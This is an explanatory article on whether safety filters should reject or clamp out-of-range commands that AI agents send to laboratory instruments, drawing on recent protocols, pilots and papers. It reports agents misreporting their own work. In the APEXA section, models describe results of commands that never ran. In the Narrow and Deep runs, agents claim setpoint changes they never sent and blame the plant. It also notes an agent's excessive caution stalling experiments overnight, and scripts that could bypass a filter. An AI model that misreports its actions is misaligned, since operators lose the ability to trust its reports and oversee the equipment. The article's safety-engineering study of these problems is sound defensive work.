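# Rejecting or clamping out-of-range commands when AI agents run laboratory instruments

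## How an AI agent's command reaches a laboratory instrument

Laboratory instruments receive commands as numbers, such as a temperature for a reactor to hold, a flow rate for a pump or a position for a microscope stage. Scientists usually type these numbers in or write scripts that send them. In a self-driving laboratory, an AI system picks the numbers, sends them to the equipment, reads the results and picks again.

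Most instruments have settings that would break the equipment, spoil the sample or hurt someone. Such accidents range from near-misses to catastrophic failures, according to *Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* (2024), a perspective article. When the AI system sends a command for such a setting, the software between it and the instrument can reject the command, so that the instrument receives no new value. Or it can clamp the command, replacing the out-of-range number with the nearest end of the permitted range and sending that on. Both responses keep the instrument within its limits but lead to different experiments.

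For example, a reactor might be at 25 °C, with an upper limit of 80 °C, when the agent (the AI system that chooses the settings) requests 95 °C. The reactor figures here and below are illustrative.

### From the request to the heater

A common kind of AI agent is a language model, which produces text and cannot switch on a heater itself. Developers therefore give it tools, which are functions that an ordinary program runs for it. To use one, the model writes a tool call, a short structured message containing the function's name and the values to pass to it, such as `set_temperature(95)`. Isola (2026), in *Robot-Use Agents*, treats a robot as another tool, alongside calculators and web search. Strands Agents, an agent toolkit that Amazon Web Services supports, does this in two lines of code in *Robots working together*. The first line creates a robot arm, and the second adds it to the agent's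 list of tools. The arm is simulated by default, but changing one argument makes the same agent code control the physical arm.

The call then goes to the safety filter, the software that checks each command and decides what to send on. Some laboratories build this check into the driver, and others put it in higher-level software. Automata (2026), whose LINQ software schedules laboratory robots, described a case in which a tube rack was not where it was expected. Claude, Anthropic's language model, worked out where the rack was and proposed steps to recover it, and LINQ assessed those steps before carrying them out. A command may go through several checks before it reaches the instrument, and they may not all respond to a bad value in the same way.

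Commands that pass through the filter go to the driver, which translates them from a general form into messages that a particular device can process. In August 2026 Anthropic published an outline of a common driver, the Model Hardware Standard (MHS), which it began developing with the HHMI Janelia Research Campus, a biomedical research centre. An MHS driver works with simple commands such as "read" (get the temperature) and "write" (set the temperature). An agent can reach the driver through a command line, code files or the Model Context Protocol, an existing standard for connecting AI models to software tools.

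Older drivers have much the same structure. MagScope's *Connect Your Hardware*, a guide for users of a microscope-control program, lists what the driver for a focus motor must provide: a command to move to a position, and ways to read the current position, check whether the motor is still moving, and get the lowest and highest positions allowed. The move command returns no value, so a program has to read the position separately to determine where the motor went.

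In the last step, the command goes from the computer to the device's own controller. In Liquid Handling Robotics' *Host-Peripheral Communication Protocol*, the host computer sends command messages, the controller sends back responses, and only the controller manages the hardware directly. The reactor's equivalent is a temperature controller, which stores a setpoint (the temperature it has to reach or hold), compares it with the thermometer reading, and repeatedly adjusts the heater power until the two match. The agent can therefore affect the heater only by changing the setpoint, and only if the filter allows the change.

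### Requested, applied and measured values

The reply travels the same route in reverse and can carry three temperatures. The requested value is what the agent asked for, the applied value is the setpoint the instrument received, and the measured value is the temperature the instrument reached, according to a sensor.

| | If the filter clamps | If the filter rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Requested value | 95 °C | 95 °C |
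| Applied value | 80 °C | none; the setpoint stays at 25 °C |
| Measured value, after the reactor settles | about 79.6 °C | about 25 °C |

The 0.4 °C difference between the applied and measured temperatures has physical causes: heat loss, slight oscillation around the controller's target, and thermometer error. A software rule caused the 15 °C difference between the requested and applied temperatures. An agent that receives only the 95 °C request and the 79.6 °C measurement sees a single difference of 15.4 °C, and cannot tell whether the software changed its request or the heater is failing.

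The acknowledgement and the temperature reading also arrive at different times. If the reactor warms by 2 °C a minute, the climb from 25 to 80 °C takes 27.5 minutes. The driver can acknowledge the write in a fraction of a second, while the thermometer still reads 25 °C. At that moment the reading is the same whether the command was clamped or rejected, so the agent can learn which happened only from the acknowledgement. "Success" in the acknowledgement can mean only that the controller accepted a number.

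### What the agent does with the reply

A language model receives the reply as text, alongside its instructions and the earlier steps of the experiment, and uses all of it to write the next call. *Anthropic wants Claude to run life sciences R&D* (Buntz, 2026) describes MHS as carrying instructions to the equipment and returning measurements for the agent to interpret. *Model Hardware Standard*, a review of the early trials by the IT company noze, describes a pilot at Carnegie Mellon University in which an agent ran a dose-response experiment with a top concentration of 200 µg/mL. The readings saturated and the fitted curve was poor, so the agent discarded the plate, reduced the top concentration to 100 µg/mL and repeated the experiment on a new plate. The agent's inference was sensible, but it depended on the first plate having actually held the concentrations the agent believed it held.

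The other kind of agent is an optimisation algorithm. It keeps a table of the settings tried and their results, fits a mathematical model to the table, and uses the model to choose the next settings. It does not read messages and relies on the numbers it receives from the connecting program, so if that program records the yield from an 80 °C run as the yield at 95 °C, the algorithm cannot detect the error. A rejected command produces no yield, so the programmer has to decide what, if anything, to enter in the table instead.

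Some systems do both jobs at once. QuEra, a quantum computing company, gave the language model Claude an optimiser's work: tuning a laser lock that depends on 12 interdependent control parameters. According to noze, the agent ran 363 experiments over 16 unattended hours and cut the residual error from the 15.7 mV a specialist had achieved to 1.55 mV. For an earlier task on the same laser, writing a script to recover the lock, QuEra had split the work among four separate instances of Claude. One proposed a change, one wrote it into the script, one ran the script on the laser and logged every step, and one read the log and decided what to change next. This last instance had not sent the commands, so it relied on the log to learn how the laser had responded.

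Sometimes no agent reads the reply when it arrives. Anthropic describes agents chaining driver commands into code files so that devices can run for a long time or faster than the model can reason. Such a script might set the reactor to 95 °C and then wait until the thermometer shows 95 °C. If the filter clamps the command to 80 °C, the script will wait forever unless it checks the applied value or has a time limit. Rejecting the command also makes the script hang if it ignores the error.

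### Three kinds of limit

The ceiling in the example is a range limit, the simplest kind. It gives one setting a lowest and a highest permitted value, *a* ≤ *x* ≤ *b*, and the filter can check it from the requested number alone. If the agent requests 95 °C and the ceiling is 80 °C, the nearest permitted value is clearly 80 °C.

A rate limit restricts how fast a setting may change. If the old setpoint is *x*₀, the new one is *x*₁ and the time between them is Δ*t*, the rule is |*x*₁ − *x*₀| ≤ *r*Δ*t*, where *r* is the fastest permitted change. Suppose the reactor has a glass wall that may crack if the setpoint rises by more than 2 °C a minute. A request for 60 °C is inside the range, but if it is sent one minute after a setpoint of 25 °C, it breaks the rate limit, which allows at most 27 °C at that point. To check this, the filter has to store the last setpoint it sent and the time it sent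 it. Robot arms need both range and rate limits. According to TNW's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude*, a vendor can use an MHS file to restrict both the angles and the speeds at which an AI system may move a heavy arm.

A joint limit applies to a combination of settings. For example, a concentrated mixture reacts faster and gives off more heat, so a chemist might require *T* + 20*c* ≤ 100, with the temperature *T* in °C and the concentration *c* in mol/L. This allows 80 °C at 1 mol/L but only 60 °C at 2 mol/L. A request for 75 °C at 1.5 mol/L is within the individual maximums of 80 °C and 2 mol/L, but it breaks the joint limit because 75 + 30 = 105. The right correction is no longer obvious, because cooling to 70 °C or diluting to 1.25 mol/L would satisfy the rule but produce different experiments.

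Joint limits can also involve the state of another device. BCDA-APS's *Motion interlocks* documents one from an X-ray facility, where the software blocks the motor that turns a sample stage unless the laser optics are in a permitted state. The code checks this condition before it writes anything to the control system, and raises an error if it isn't met. It checks again during the move whenever certain signals change, and stops the motor if the condition no longer holds. The second check is for commands that become unsafe after the agent sends them.

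### Why the limits sit outside the agent

The simplest place to put a limit is in the agent's instructions, such as "never go above 80 °C". That helps, and a good model will nearly always comply. But the instruction is only one of the inputs that affect the model's commands, and it can't block a command for 95 °C if the model gets it wrong. A laboratory also can't assume that the equipment will catch the mistake. The documentation of PyroLab, a library of instrument drivers, warns users that its software "may or may not perform checks" on their inputs, and that any protection in a device's firmware depends on the device and is untested.

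Language models also misunderstand some physical events. In a pilot at the drug company Genentech, Claude was transferring protein solutions that tend to foam, and bubbles caused errors. Claude retried in the same well with different parameters, which stirred the liquid and produced more bubbles, until the researchers explained the cause. Anthropic says that Claude's spatial and physical reasoning still needs expert oversight. Isola thinks such limitations are starting to disappear with newer models, and that may well be right. Better models would make out-of-range requests rarer, but they would not eliminate slips such as a value in Fahrenheit sent to a Celsius controller, or a script that computes its setpoint from a faulty reading.

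An agent's own caution is a poor substitute for a limit because it is inconsistent. At QuEra, the agent often waited for human approval before steps it judged slightly risky, and some experiments stayed paused all night. The QuEra team preferred that to too little caution. But the agent that was too careful with the laser ran on the same family of models as the one that kept stirring the foam. A filter with an 80 °C ceiling handles the same command the same way every time, and engineers can test it before any experiment starts.

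Another, practical reason is that the ceiling depends on the vessel, whichever agent is using it. *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI* (Forlini, 2026) reports that MHS works with any language model, so a laboratory can replace the model without changing the equipment. An optimisation algorithm does not account for hazards that nobody has put into its search space. When agents write their own control code, a list of approved tool calls no longer covers everything they might do. QLab's *Can large language models (LLMs) safely run quantum experiments?* explains that researchers at the Duke Quantum Center and the National Quantum Laboratory built a safety-gated control system for trapped-ion experiments to address this problem.

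A limit enforced outside the model works only if every command passes through it. If the filter is in the tool that the model calls, but the model can also run a script that sends commands directly to the driver, those commands bypass the filter. A check inside the driver covers commands from both the tool and the script.

### What the Model Hardware Standard leaves open

MHS follows that last approach and also gives the agent the limits in advance. The driver generates a reference file from users' ordinary-language descriptions of a device. The file lists what the device can measure, what an agent can adjust and, in Anthropic's words, "what safety limits will be enforced". An agent that has read the file should rarely send an out-of-range command, such as setting the reactor to 95 °C.

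Anthropic's announcement of 27 August 2026 does not specify whether the driver refuses an out-of-limit write or changes it. Its partners describe the limits in similar terms. Strands Agents states that devices declare their bounds, interlocks and emergency stops, and that agents "operate within them by default". MBF Bioscience, which is adding MHS to its microscope software, writes of "device-declared safety bounds", and QuEra of an agent controlling roughly $0.7 million of hardware "inside human-set safety bounds". All of these descriptions fit both a driver that rejects an out-of-range command and one that clamps it to the limit.

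The one published safety test also does not show whether the system rejects or clamps out-of-range values. The Carnegie Mellon team deliberately created six faults: a missing plate, a rotated plate, a busy reader, a disconnected camera, an unreachable device and an active emergency stop. The system blocked all six before any device moved, which is good evidence that it can refuse to act. But none of the faults involved an out-of-range number, so there was no value to clamp.

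Anthropic says it will make the standard open source after the preview. On 29 August noze found no public specification or official code repository, and no documentation that answers the question seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The answer may also come to matter legally, because a new EU machinery regulation that takes effect on 20 January 2027 covers AI-based safety functions. TNW argues that a file restricting a robot arm's speed and angles performs such a function.

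Until a specification is available, whoever writes each driver chooses whether to reject or clamp out-of-range commands, and existing laboratory software does both. The X-ray facility's interlock raises an error and leaves the motor where it is. MagScope clips a focus position beyond the motor's range to the nearest limit and issues a warning.

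## What rejecting a command does

When a filter rejects a command, as the X-ray facility's interlock does, it sends nothing to the instrument, which keeps its old setpoint. The caller (the agent or script that sent the command) receives an error.

In symbols, let *x*₀ be the setpoint in force, *r* the requested value and *S* the set of permitted values. With a rejecting filter, the next setpoint *x*₁ is

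*x*₁ = *r* if *r* is in *S*; otherwise *x*₁ = *x*₀, and the caller gets an error.

Every setpoint the instrument holds is therefore either the one it started with or one that a caller requested, not a value introduced by the filter.

Rejecting a command can still have physical effects because the old setpoint stays in force, so the safety of a rejection depends on that setpoint. In the running example the effects are slight, because the mixture stays at 25 °C. But suppose the reactor is at 75 °C, the lower limit is 5 °C, and the agent tries to stop a reaction by requesting −10 °C (again, illustrative numbers). The filter rejects the request, and the controller keeps the mixture at 75 °C until a valid command arrives.

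### Emergency stops and missing replies

Rejecting a command doesn't change what the instrument is doing, but an emergency stop does. *LAP* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Lab Agent Protocol, a set of message rules for AI agents and instruments, and gives the emergency stop its own command. This command skips the queue, works even if another agent has reserved the instrument, and ends any unfinished task as "failed". A task that the instrument's software rejects never starts. After a rejection, the agent can send a corrected command straight away, but after an emergency stop, someone usually has to check the equipment and the sample first.

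A filter could also discard a bad command without replying. The setpoint would not change, so the instrument would be just as well protected, but the caller could not tell a refusal from a lost message or a slow device.

A language model may respond as if a command had run, even when no reply came back. *APEXA* (Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent system for analysing X-ray data at the Advanced Photon Source, a research facility at Argonne National Laboratory. The gateway that connected the system to its language models could drop a tool call without reporting it. When asked to compare two calibrations, models then produced complete reports, with a table of results and file sizes, for commands that had never run. The team added a check in code. If a response contains a tool call but no tool ran, the software sends a correction and makes the model try again. After repeated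 failures, it reports that nothing was executed. The lost commands were for analysis, but an agent could make the same mistake if a filter silently dropped its instrument command.

### What the error contains

The simplest error message is just "command rejected". An agent that gets this after requesting 95 °C knows that 95 °C is too high, but not what the limit is. It could search by halving the gap between the highest value known to work and the lowest known to fail. Starting from 25 °C and 95 °C, it needs seven more commands to find the 80 °C limit to within 1 °C. The filter would accept three of those seven (60, 77.5 and about 79.7 °C) and send them to the heater, so the search would heat the sample. If the command also set a flow rate and a stirring speed, the agent would not know which setting to change.

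When an error message includes the setting and its limit, the agent does not have to search for a permitted value. In *Schema-Bound LLM Control of Scientific Instrumentation through Model Context Protocol Skills*, dos Reis and Dravid (2026) built microscope tools that return such errors. Each tool has a schema, which lists its arguments with their types, units and permitted ranges. The server checks every call against the schema before it contacts the microscope's driver. In one test, the researchers told an agent to tilt the sample stage to 95°, past its 80° limit. The server rejected the call with the message "alpha_deg must be ≤ 80", and the agent reported this to the operator and proposed an angle within the range. The filter could also suggest an acceptable value itself.

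That test was a single case on a simulated microscope, so it shows that a model can use this kind of error, but not how reliably models do so. The researchers call the schema a bound on what the agent can execute, not a safety system. The schema has no information about the sample, so it can accept an angle within ±80° that is wrong for that sample.

### What current systems refuse

Commands that omit a required setting are also worth rejecting. If an agent proposes a reactor run without a stirring speed, many programs would fill in a default, and the experiment would run with a setting the agent did not choose and may not know about. Reed, Daly and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics*, avoid this in PhysKit, their framework for AI-assisted physics research. Before an experiment starts, PhysKit rejects any proposal that omits a required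 setting or puts one outside its range, so the agent can fix the mistake without using instrument time. The team used this mode to set up a magnetic resonance spectrometer in a campaign of 151 experiments over 20.8 hours on real hardware. The microscope schemas are more permissive because they include default values.

In EAA (Du, Luo and colleagues, 2026), another agent system at the Advanced Photon Source, the functions that control instruments check their own inputs. If a value such as a motor position is out of range, the function throws an exception, an error that stops it immediately, so the code that would move the motor never runs. The error goes back to the agent, which revises its call.

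EAA is less strict about the order of steps. When the agent focuses the X-ray microscope, it is supposed to scan a line, adjust the lens and then take an image. If it departs from this order, the software issues a warning that the agent may ignore. During one real focusing run, the agent repeated a line scan because the first one showed no clear peak. A hard refusal would have blocked that reasonable retry. It seems sensible to refuse commands that could damage equipment but only warn about departures from the usual procedure.

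Some commands cannot be clamped because they have no number to correct. In *LabEvolver*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) built an agent that prepares solutions with a robot arm. Its safety gate checks whether each command is well formed, fits the current stage of the experiment and is physically feasible. For example, the gate blocks a command to pick up the pH meter while the arm is still holding a test tube. When it blocks a command, the gate returns a structured log that identifies the violation, and the agent uses this log to make a new plan.

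APEXA's motor controls have a "jog-duration cap", which limits how long a motor can be jogged, or kept running in one direction. The paper's description suggests that the software refuses a jog that exceeds the cap rather than shortening it. With a hypothetical 10-second cap, it would refuse a 60-second jog instead of running the motor for 10 seconds. Tripathi and colleagues tested the motor controls with 50 dangerous scenarios, including runaway jogs, and defined the correct outcome of every one as an informative error with no motor command sent. Shortening a jog would not meet that definition, because the software would still send a command.

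Four language models ran the scenarios on a simulated motor controller. With the limits enforced in code, none of the 200 trials produced an unsafe command. With the same rules only in the model's instructions, 15 did. The zero is expected because the checks run before every motor command, whatever the model writes. The 15 failures are better evidence of why the checks are needed. Nine were very large single moves and four were positions out of range. None was a runaway jog, so the comparison gives no evidence that the models needed the cap meant to prevent one.

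### The Lab Agent Protocol's rule

Each of these teams chose rejection for its own system, but Zhu and colleagues would require it for any instrument that uses their protocol. Each instrument would have a program, called an Instrument Agent, that publishes a signed description of the instrument's capabilities and physical limits. This program must "reject or abort" a task if its parameters fall outside those limits or a hardware interlock is not satisfied. A driver that changed 95 °C to 80 °C and continued would break this rule.

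A rejected scan leaves the sample untouched, while a scan aborted after ten minutes may leave it partly measured or damaged by the beam. The protocol therefore checks a task's parameters as soon as the agent submits it, before it joins the queue. Aborting is for problems that appear later, such as a door that opens during the scan.

An agent that sends an out-of-range value receives error −33010, which includes the parameter and its limit. Other refusals have their own codes because they call for different responses. If another agent has reserved the instrument, the error includes the holder and the time the reservation ends, so the caller can wait. If the calibration has expired, the Instrument Agent must refuse even a command that is within every limit, so changing the values will not help.

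Zhu and colleagues had not implemented the protocol when they published it in June 2026. They planned to start with a simulated X-ray instrument on a laptop. The argument for these error codes is therefore based on what agents should find useful, without measurements of how agents respond to them. The rule also depends on accurate limits. If a laboratory publishes a limit of 120 °C for a vessel that fails at 90 °C, the software will accept a command for 95 °C and still comply with the protocol.

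### Commands that a person has approved

Another reason to reject a command instead of changing it is that a person may have approved the original. Suppose a chemist forgets that a vessel's limit is 80 °C and approves a request to heat a mixture in it to 95 °C. If the filter lowers the value to 80 °C, the reactor heats the mixture to a temperature that may be harmless but that nobody approved.

The Lab Agent Protocol enforces this with single-use tokens, which are signed digital permissions. Each token contains a hash, a short fingerprint that a program calculates from the instrument, the operation and the exact parameters. Before it acts, the Instrument Agent calculates the hash of the command it received and compares it with the hash in the token. Changing 95 °C to 80 °C produces a different hash, so the token no longer works. The calculation converts units first, so 368.15 K would still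 match 95 °C.

Zhu and colleagues designed the hash to stop an agent from getting approval for a gentle operation and then using that approval for a more aggressive one. But the hash only shows whether the parameters changed, not in which direction, so it also blocks well-meant reductions.

Duke's trapped-ion control system works similarly. It requires a token for every tool call, tied to that call's exact contents (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026, *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code*). When an agent submits a script, the filter first runs it in a simulation and compares each operation with preset limits for each device. If every operation is within the limits, the filter issues a token and stores the script's hash so that an identical script can skip the simulation next time. A script with even one changed character must be checked again.

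A stored approval remains valid until the operator cancels it, even if the operator has since tightened a limit. An exact match therefore proves that the filter approved the script, but not that the script meets the current limits.

The argument from approval is much weaker when the approval covers a range, as with the trapped-ion system's automatic tokens. Each token fits only one script, but nobody reads that script. The operator approved a range of values in advance by setting the limits, and the filter issues a token for any script whose values fall within them. A filter that clamped a value could simulate the changed script and issue a new token. For the most sensitive operations, a person issues the token and may allow it to be used several times.

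The Lab Agent Protocol also allows standing permissions for operations that are costly or hard to reverse. Zhu and colleagues recommend these permissions for frequent operations, since people who have to approve too many requests stop reading them. If the chemist has approved any temperature up to 80 °C, then clamping 95 °C to 80 °C stays within that approval. The clamped run may still not make sense as an experiment, because the chemist may have expected the agent to have a reason for its choice, and nobody chose 80 °C.

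A filter could also clamp the value before asking for approval. The chemist would then see 80 °C, and the token would cover that value. The Lab Agent Protocol prevents this with a separate rule that out-of-limit tasks must be rejected, but using tokens doesn't itself require rejection.

If a person has approved an exact command, that is a strong reason to reject it rather than let the software change it. In the Lab Agent Protocol, this mostly applies to hazardous work, such as high voltages, lasers and chemicals that ignite in air, where a person must sign each command. Approval is little help in deciding whether to reject or clamp a command for a routine heating step.

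### Learning the limits from refusals

Agents can also discover limits by running into them. In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) tested this on a real air-handling plant in South Korea that supplies very dry air to a test chamber. They told language-model agents the goal of each run but not which setpoint the agents could change or what its limits were. In one task, the agent had to raise the dew point of the air leaving the chamber to between −24 and −21 °C. It could change only the humidity setpoint, which was limited to between 3% and 7%. In the other task, it had to change the supply air temperature to warm the chamber by about 0.6 °C.

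Every command went through a safety layer that checked whether the run allowed that setpoint, whether the value was in range, and whether a person had recently changed something at the plant. The layer also limited the size of each step and the total change, and enforced a waiting time between changes. It recorded every command, accepted or refused.

Over 14 runs, 61 commands reached the layer and it refused 25. Fifteen were for a setpoint that the run did not allow, nine exceeded the limit on total change, and one would have changed the setpoint too much in a single step. Clamping would not have helped with the first fifteen, because a command for the wrong setpoint has no nearest permitted value. It also would not have helped an agent that had already reached the limit on total change, because the nearest permitted value would have been the current setpoint.

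Despite the refusals, the agents reached the target band in 12 of the 14 runs. Some recovered quickly. In one run, the layer refused the agent's attempt to adjust the drying rotor, and ten seconds later the agent raised the humidity setpoint to 6% and left it there. All eight dew-point runs reached the band within 21 minutes of the first accepted command. Four of the six temperature runs did so in about an hour. The other two started with the chamber unusually warm, and Joo and Kim do not think those runs show whether the target was achievable.

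Joo and Kim ended a run if the layer refused five commands in a row. This happened once, when an agent kept asking for more change after reaching the total limit. Because an agent can keep making the same kind of request after a refusal, a cap on consecutive refusals is a sensible safeguard.

These runs are the best evidence here that rejection works, because the plant was real and the agents had to handle the refusals themselves. But each task needed only one setpoint, and the agents had detailed information about the plant. Joo and Kim also did not compare these runs with others in which the agents knew the limits in advance. With a list of allowed setpoints, the agents could probably have avoided most of the 25 refusals.

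Refusals also cannot correct an agent that has stopped sending commands, because the safety layer has nothing to refuse and so returns no error message to alert the agent. In at least four runs, agents reported setpoint changes that they had not made. One agent sent nothing for 3 hours and 10 minutes while reporting five changes. When it noticed that the setpoint had not moved, it blamed the plant.

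### What refusals cost

A refusal takes a fraction of a second, but the agent then has to work out a new command, which delays the experiment. The LabEvolver trials give some idea of the delay. Wang and colleagues had three language models adjust a solution to pH 5 with the robot arm. The agent had only the feedback from the current trial in one set of runs, and in the other it also had notes from earlier trials, including records of blocked actions. All six runs reached the target.

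| Model | Without earlier notes | With earlier notes |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2 refusals, 872 seconds | 0 refusals, 652 seconds |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 15 refusals, 2,311 seconds | 2 refusals, 609 seconds |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 refusal, 1,317 seconds | 0 refusals, 1,145 seconds |

The average fell from 6 refusals to 0.67, mostly because of the Qwen run. That run was also slow because, without the notes, the agent added acid or other reagents seven times, compared with twice when it had them. A Claude run with a simpler planning method took 2,068 seconds with no refusals. Refusals probably caused some of the delay, but they also resulted from poor planning. An agent should keep a record of refused commands so it doesn't have to rediscover the same limits in every experiment.

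Rejecting a command does much more harm when no person or program is ready to respond. If a rejection stops an overnight campaign at 10 pm and the chemist returns at 8 am, the laboratory loses ten hours of instrument time, even if the rejected temperature was only 1 °C over the limit. If the rejected command was one of a group, the others may already have taken effect.

An optimisation algorithm may keep proposing the same forbidden settings if the connecting program records nothing in the results table after a refusal. The programmer can prevent this by giving the algorithm the limits or by recording the refusal in a form the algorithm can use.

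Reed and colleagues list early and excessive stops among the common failures of AI agents in long campaigns. They recommend letting the agent vary settings freely within a safe range, and having an ordinary program start a new agent when the old one stops. PhysKit limits settings to levels the hardware can sustain, which are below its absolute maximum. This protects the equipment, but the gate will also refuse some settings that the hardware could have survived briefly.

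Some refusals need a person to resolve them, so the agent may wait for hours. The trapped-ion filter blocks any script that uses a device without configured limits, and it blocks scripts when the simulation computer is unreachable. In both cases, an operator has to decide what to do. However, when Wang and colleagues gave the filter 631 realistic calibration scripts, it approved them all.

None of those scripts measured an ion partway through and used the result to decide what to do next, which is the kind of experiment the filter handles worst. The simulation follows only one of the possible paths, so it cannot show that the others are safe, and the filter rejects such scripts when it detects them. Routine calibrations do not need this kind of decision, but resetting a qubit according to its measured state does. An agent cannot get automatic approval for that experiment by choosing different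 numbers.

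## What clamping and projection do

A filter that clamps avoids the wait that follows a refusal, because it works out a permitted value itself and sends that to the instrument. For one setting with a lowest and a highest permitted value, the rule fits on a line. If the agent requests *u*, the filter applies

*v* = min(max(*u*, low), high).

Clamping raises a value that is too low to the lower limit and reduces one that is too high to the upper limit. For example, with limits of 5 and 80 °C, a request for 95 °C becomes 80 °C, −10 °C becomes 5 °C, and 60 °C stays as it is. When a command contains several settings, clamping applies to each one separately. PyProximal, a Python library for optimisation, calls this operation a box projection, because the ranges of two settings form a rectangle and those of three form a box.

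Clamping needs no model of the instrument, and it returns an in-range value for any number the agent sends. It also behaves predictably when a command passes through several checks. If the filter's ceiling is 80 °C and the driver's is 70 °C, a request for 95 °C becomes 70 °C whichever check comes first.

A simple rate limit works the same way, except that the allowed range moves with the setpoint. The glass reactor's limit is 2 °C a minute, so if the agent requests 60 °C one minute after a setpoint of 25 °C, the driver sets 27 °C. The reactor then stays at 27 °C unless the agent repeats the request or the driver keeps raising the setpoint. If the driver keeps raising it, the reactor reaches the requested 60 °C after 17.5 minutes.

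### The nearest permitted point

Projection extends the idea to limits that involve several settings at once. The filter treats the whole command as a point, with one coordinate for each setting, and looks for the closest point in the permitted set *S*. In symbols, it chooses the *v* in *S* that minimises

‖*v* − *u*‖² = (*v*₁ − *u*₁)² + (*v*₂ − *u*₂)² + …

If the request is already permitted, the distance is zero and the filter changes nothing. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to protect systems that learn by trial and error.

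When each setting has only its own range, projection and clamping give the same answer. Each squared term contains one setting and no limit connects them, so the filter can minimise each term separately by moving each out-of-range number to the nearest end of its range. An example program by Skaf (2005) checks this on ten settings with random ranges, first by clamping and then with a general-purpose solver. The answers match to within about 0.0001, and the small differences in three of the ten settings are expected from a solver that stops once it is close enough. A filter that uses such a solver should therefore check the result against the limits before sending it, because it may lie just outside them.

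Clamping and projection differ when a joint limit applies to two settings. Suppose a flow reactor, in which pumps set the concentration, has ceilings of 150 °C for temperature *T* and 2.5 mol/L for concentration *c*, and a joint limit of *T* + 20*c* ≤ 160 (again, illustrative numbers). The agent requests 140 °C and 2 mol/L. Both values are in range, so clamping changes neither. But 140 + 20 × 2 = 180, which is 20 over the joint limit, and a filter that only clamps will still send the command on.

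Projection does correct it. If a request exceeds a limit of the form *a*₁*v*₁ + *a*₂*v*₂ ≤ *b* by an amount *e*, the nearest point on the limit is

*v*ᵢ = *u*ᵢ − *e* *a*ᵢ / (*a*₁² + *a*₂²).

Here *e* is 20, *a*₁ is 1 and *a*₂ is 20, so the denominator is 401. The temperature falls by 20/401, or about 0.05 °C, and the concentration falls by 400/401, or about 1 mol/L. The filter sends 139.95 °C and 1.00 mol/L, which halves the concentration but barely changes the temperature.

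That formula covers only one joint limit. If the request also breaks a separate range, the filter has to consider all the limits together. For a request of 170 °C and 1 mol/L, correcting only the joint limit gives 169.9 °C and −0.50 mol/L. Clamping that result gives 150 °C and 0 mol/L, which is permitted but runs the reactor with no reagent. The nearest permitted point is 150 °C and 0.5 mol/L. Finding it means minimising a sum of squares under linear limits, which is called a quadratic program. Solvers take milliseconds on small ones.

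### How units change the answer

If a programmer stores the concentration in mmol/L, the request becomes 140 °C and 2,000 mmol/L, and the joint limit becomes *T* + 0.02*c* ≤ 160. This limit permits the same experiments as before, but the projection formula now gives about 120.0 °C and 1,999.6 mmol/L, so the filter lowers the temperature by about 20 °C and barely changes the concentration.

Both calculations are correct. The squared distance adds a temperature term to a concentration term, so the choice of units sets their relative weight. In mol/L, a change of 1 mol/L counts the same as a change of 1 °C but does twenty times as much to satisfy the limit, so the filter cuts the concentration. In mmol/L, the same concentration change counts as much as a change of 1,000 °C, so the filter cuts the temperature instead. Switching from Celsius to kelvin would make no difference, because a degree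 is the same size in both.

Someone cleaning up the units in a driver could change every corrected experiment without changing the safety rule. The fault would be easy to miss, because a test that checked only whether the output was permitted would still pass.

One remedy is to divide each setting by a typical value before measuring the distance. If the filter divides by the two ceilings, 150 °C and 2.5 mol/L, the corrected settings are 122 °C and 1.9 mol/L whichever units are used.

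| How the filter corrects 140 °C, 2 mol/L | Temperature | Concentration | *T* + 20*c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clamping | 140 °C | 2.00 mol/L | 180, limit broken |
| Projection in °C and mol/L | 139.95 °C | 1.00 mol/L | 160 |
| Projection in °C and mmol/L | 120.0 °C | 2.00 mol/L | 160 |
| Projection in fractions of the ceilings | 122 °C | 1.90 mol/L | 160 |

The fractions are still a choice, and they affect the correction. If the laboratory fits a better pump and raises the concentration ceiling to 5 mol/L, the correction becomes about 126.2 °C and 1.69 mol/L, even though the request and the joint limit haven't changed.

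A filter can also multiply each squared difference by a weight, so that it avoids changing the settings that matter most. *Curvature-Guided Safety Filters* (Lin and Xu, 2026) describes a way to calculate the weights from the action-value function, an estimate of the long-term reward from each action. Changes that would reduce this reward more sharply get more weight. Lin and Xu prove that the weighted projection finds the best permitted action if the drop in reward is an exactly quadratic function of the change from the requested action. The weights do not affect safety, because the filter still picks from the same permitted set. In simulations of a quadrotor drone, the weighted filter lost less value than the unweighted one.

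This method would be harder to use in a laboratory. It assumes that the agent requests the action that would be best if there were no limits, and that it knows roughly how the reward falls off around that action. But an agent exploring a new reaction often requests a setting, such as 140 °C, because nobody knows the yield there. A chemist could supply rough weights by hand, since they can usually tell from the experiment's purpose which setting must stay fixed. But those weights would be specific to the experiment, so whoever wrote the driver could not have set them in advance.

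### Moving part of the way

Control engineers have another method, which works on setpoints and avoids the question of units. A reference governor sits in front of an existing controller and changes the setpoint it receives. The simplest kind, as *Command Governors with Inexact Optimization and without Invariance* (2021) describes it, searches along the straight line from the previous setpoint to the requested one. If *x*₀ is the previous setpoint, the governor applies

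*v* = *x*₀ + *κ*(*u* − *x*₀),

with the largest *κ* between 0 and 1 that the limits allow.

Suppose the flow reactor is running at 60 °C and 2 mol/L, and the agent requests 140 °C and 2 mol/L. The governor can raise the temperature three quarters of the way, to 120 °C, and leaves the concentration at 2 mol/L. Ordinary projection, with concentration measured in mol/L, would halve the concentration, even though the agent asked only for a higher temperature. The governor's result also does not depend on the units.

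The drawback is that the result depends on the reactor's previous setpoint. From 100 °C and 1 mol/L, the same request produces about 126.7 °C and 1.67 mol/L. Two agents that send identical commands can therefore get different experiments, and the record must include the previous setpoint to explain why.

A governor also checks how the system would behave on its way to the new setpoint. *Constraint Enforcement via Reference Governor in Dynamic Mode Adaptive Control* (2026) explains that the governor predicts how the system would respond if the candidate setpoint stayed constant, and accepts it only if the whole predicted response is within the limits. If a temperature controller overshoots by 3 °C, a setpoint of 80 °C briefly takes the mixture to 83 °C. Clamping would miss this overshoot, whereas a governor would start with a lower setpoint and raise it as the reactor settled.

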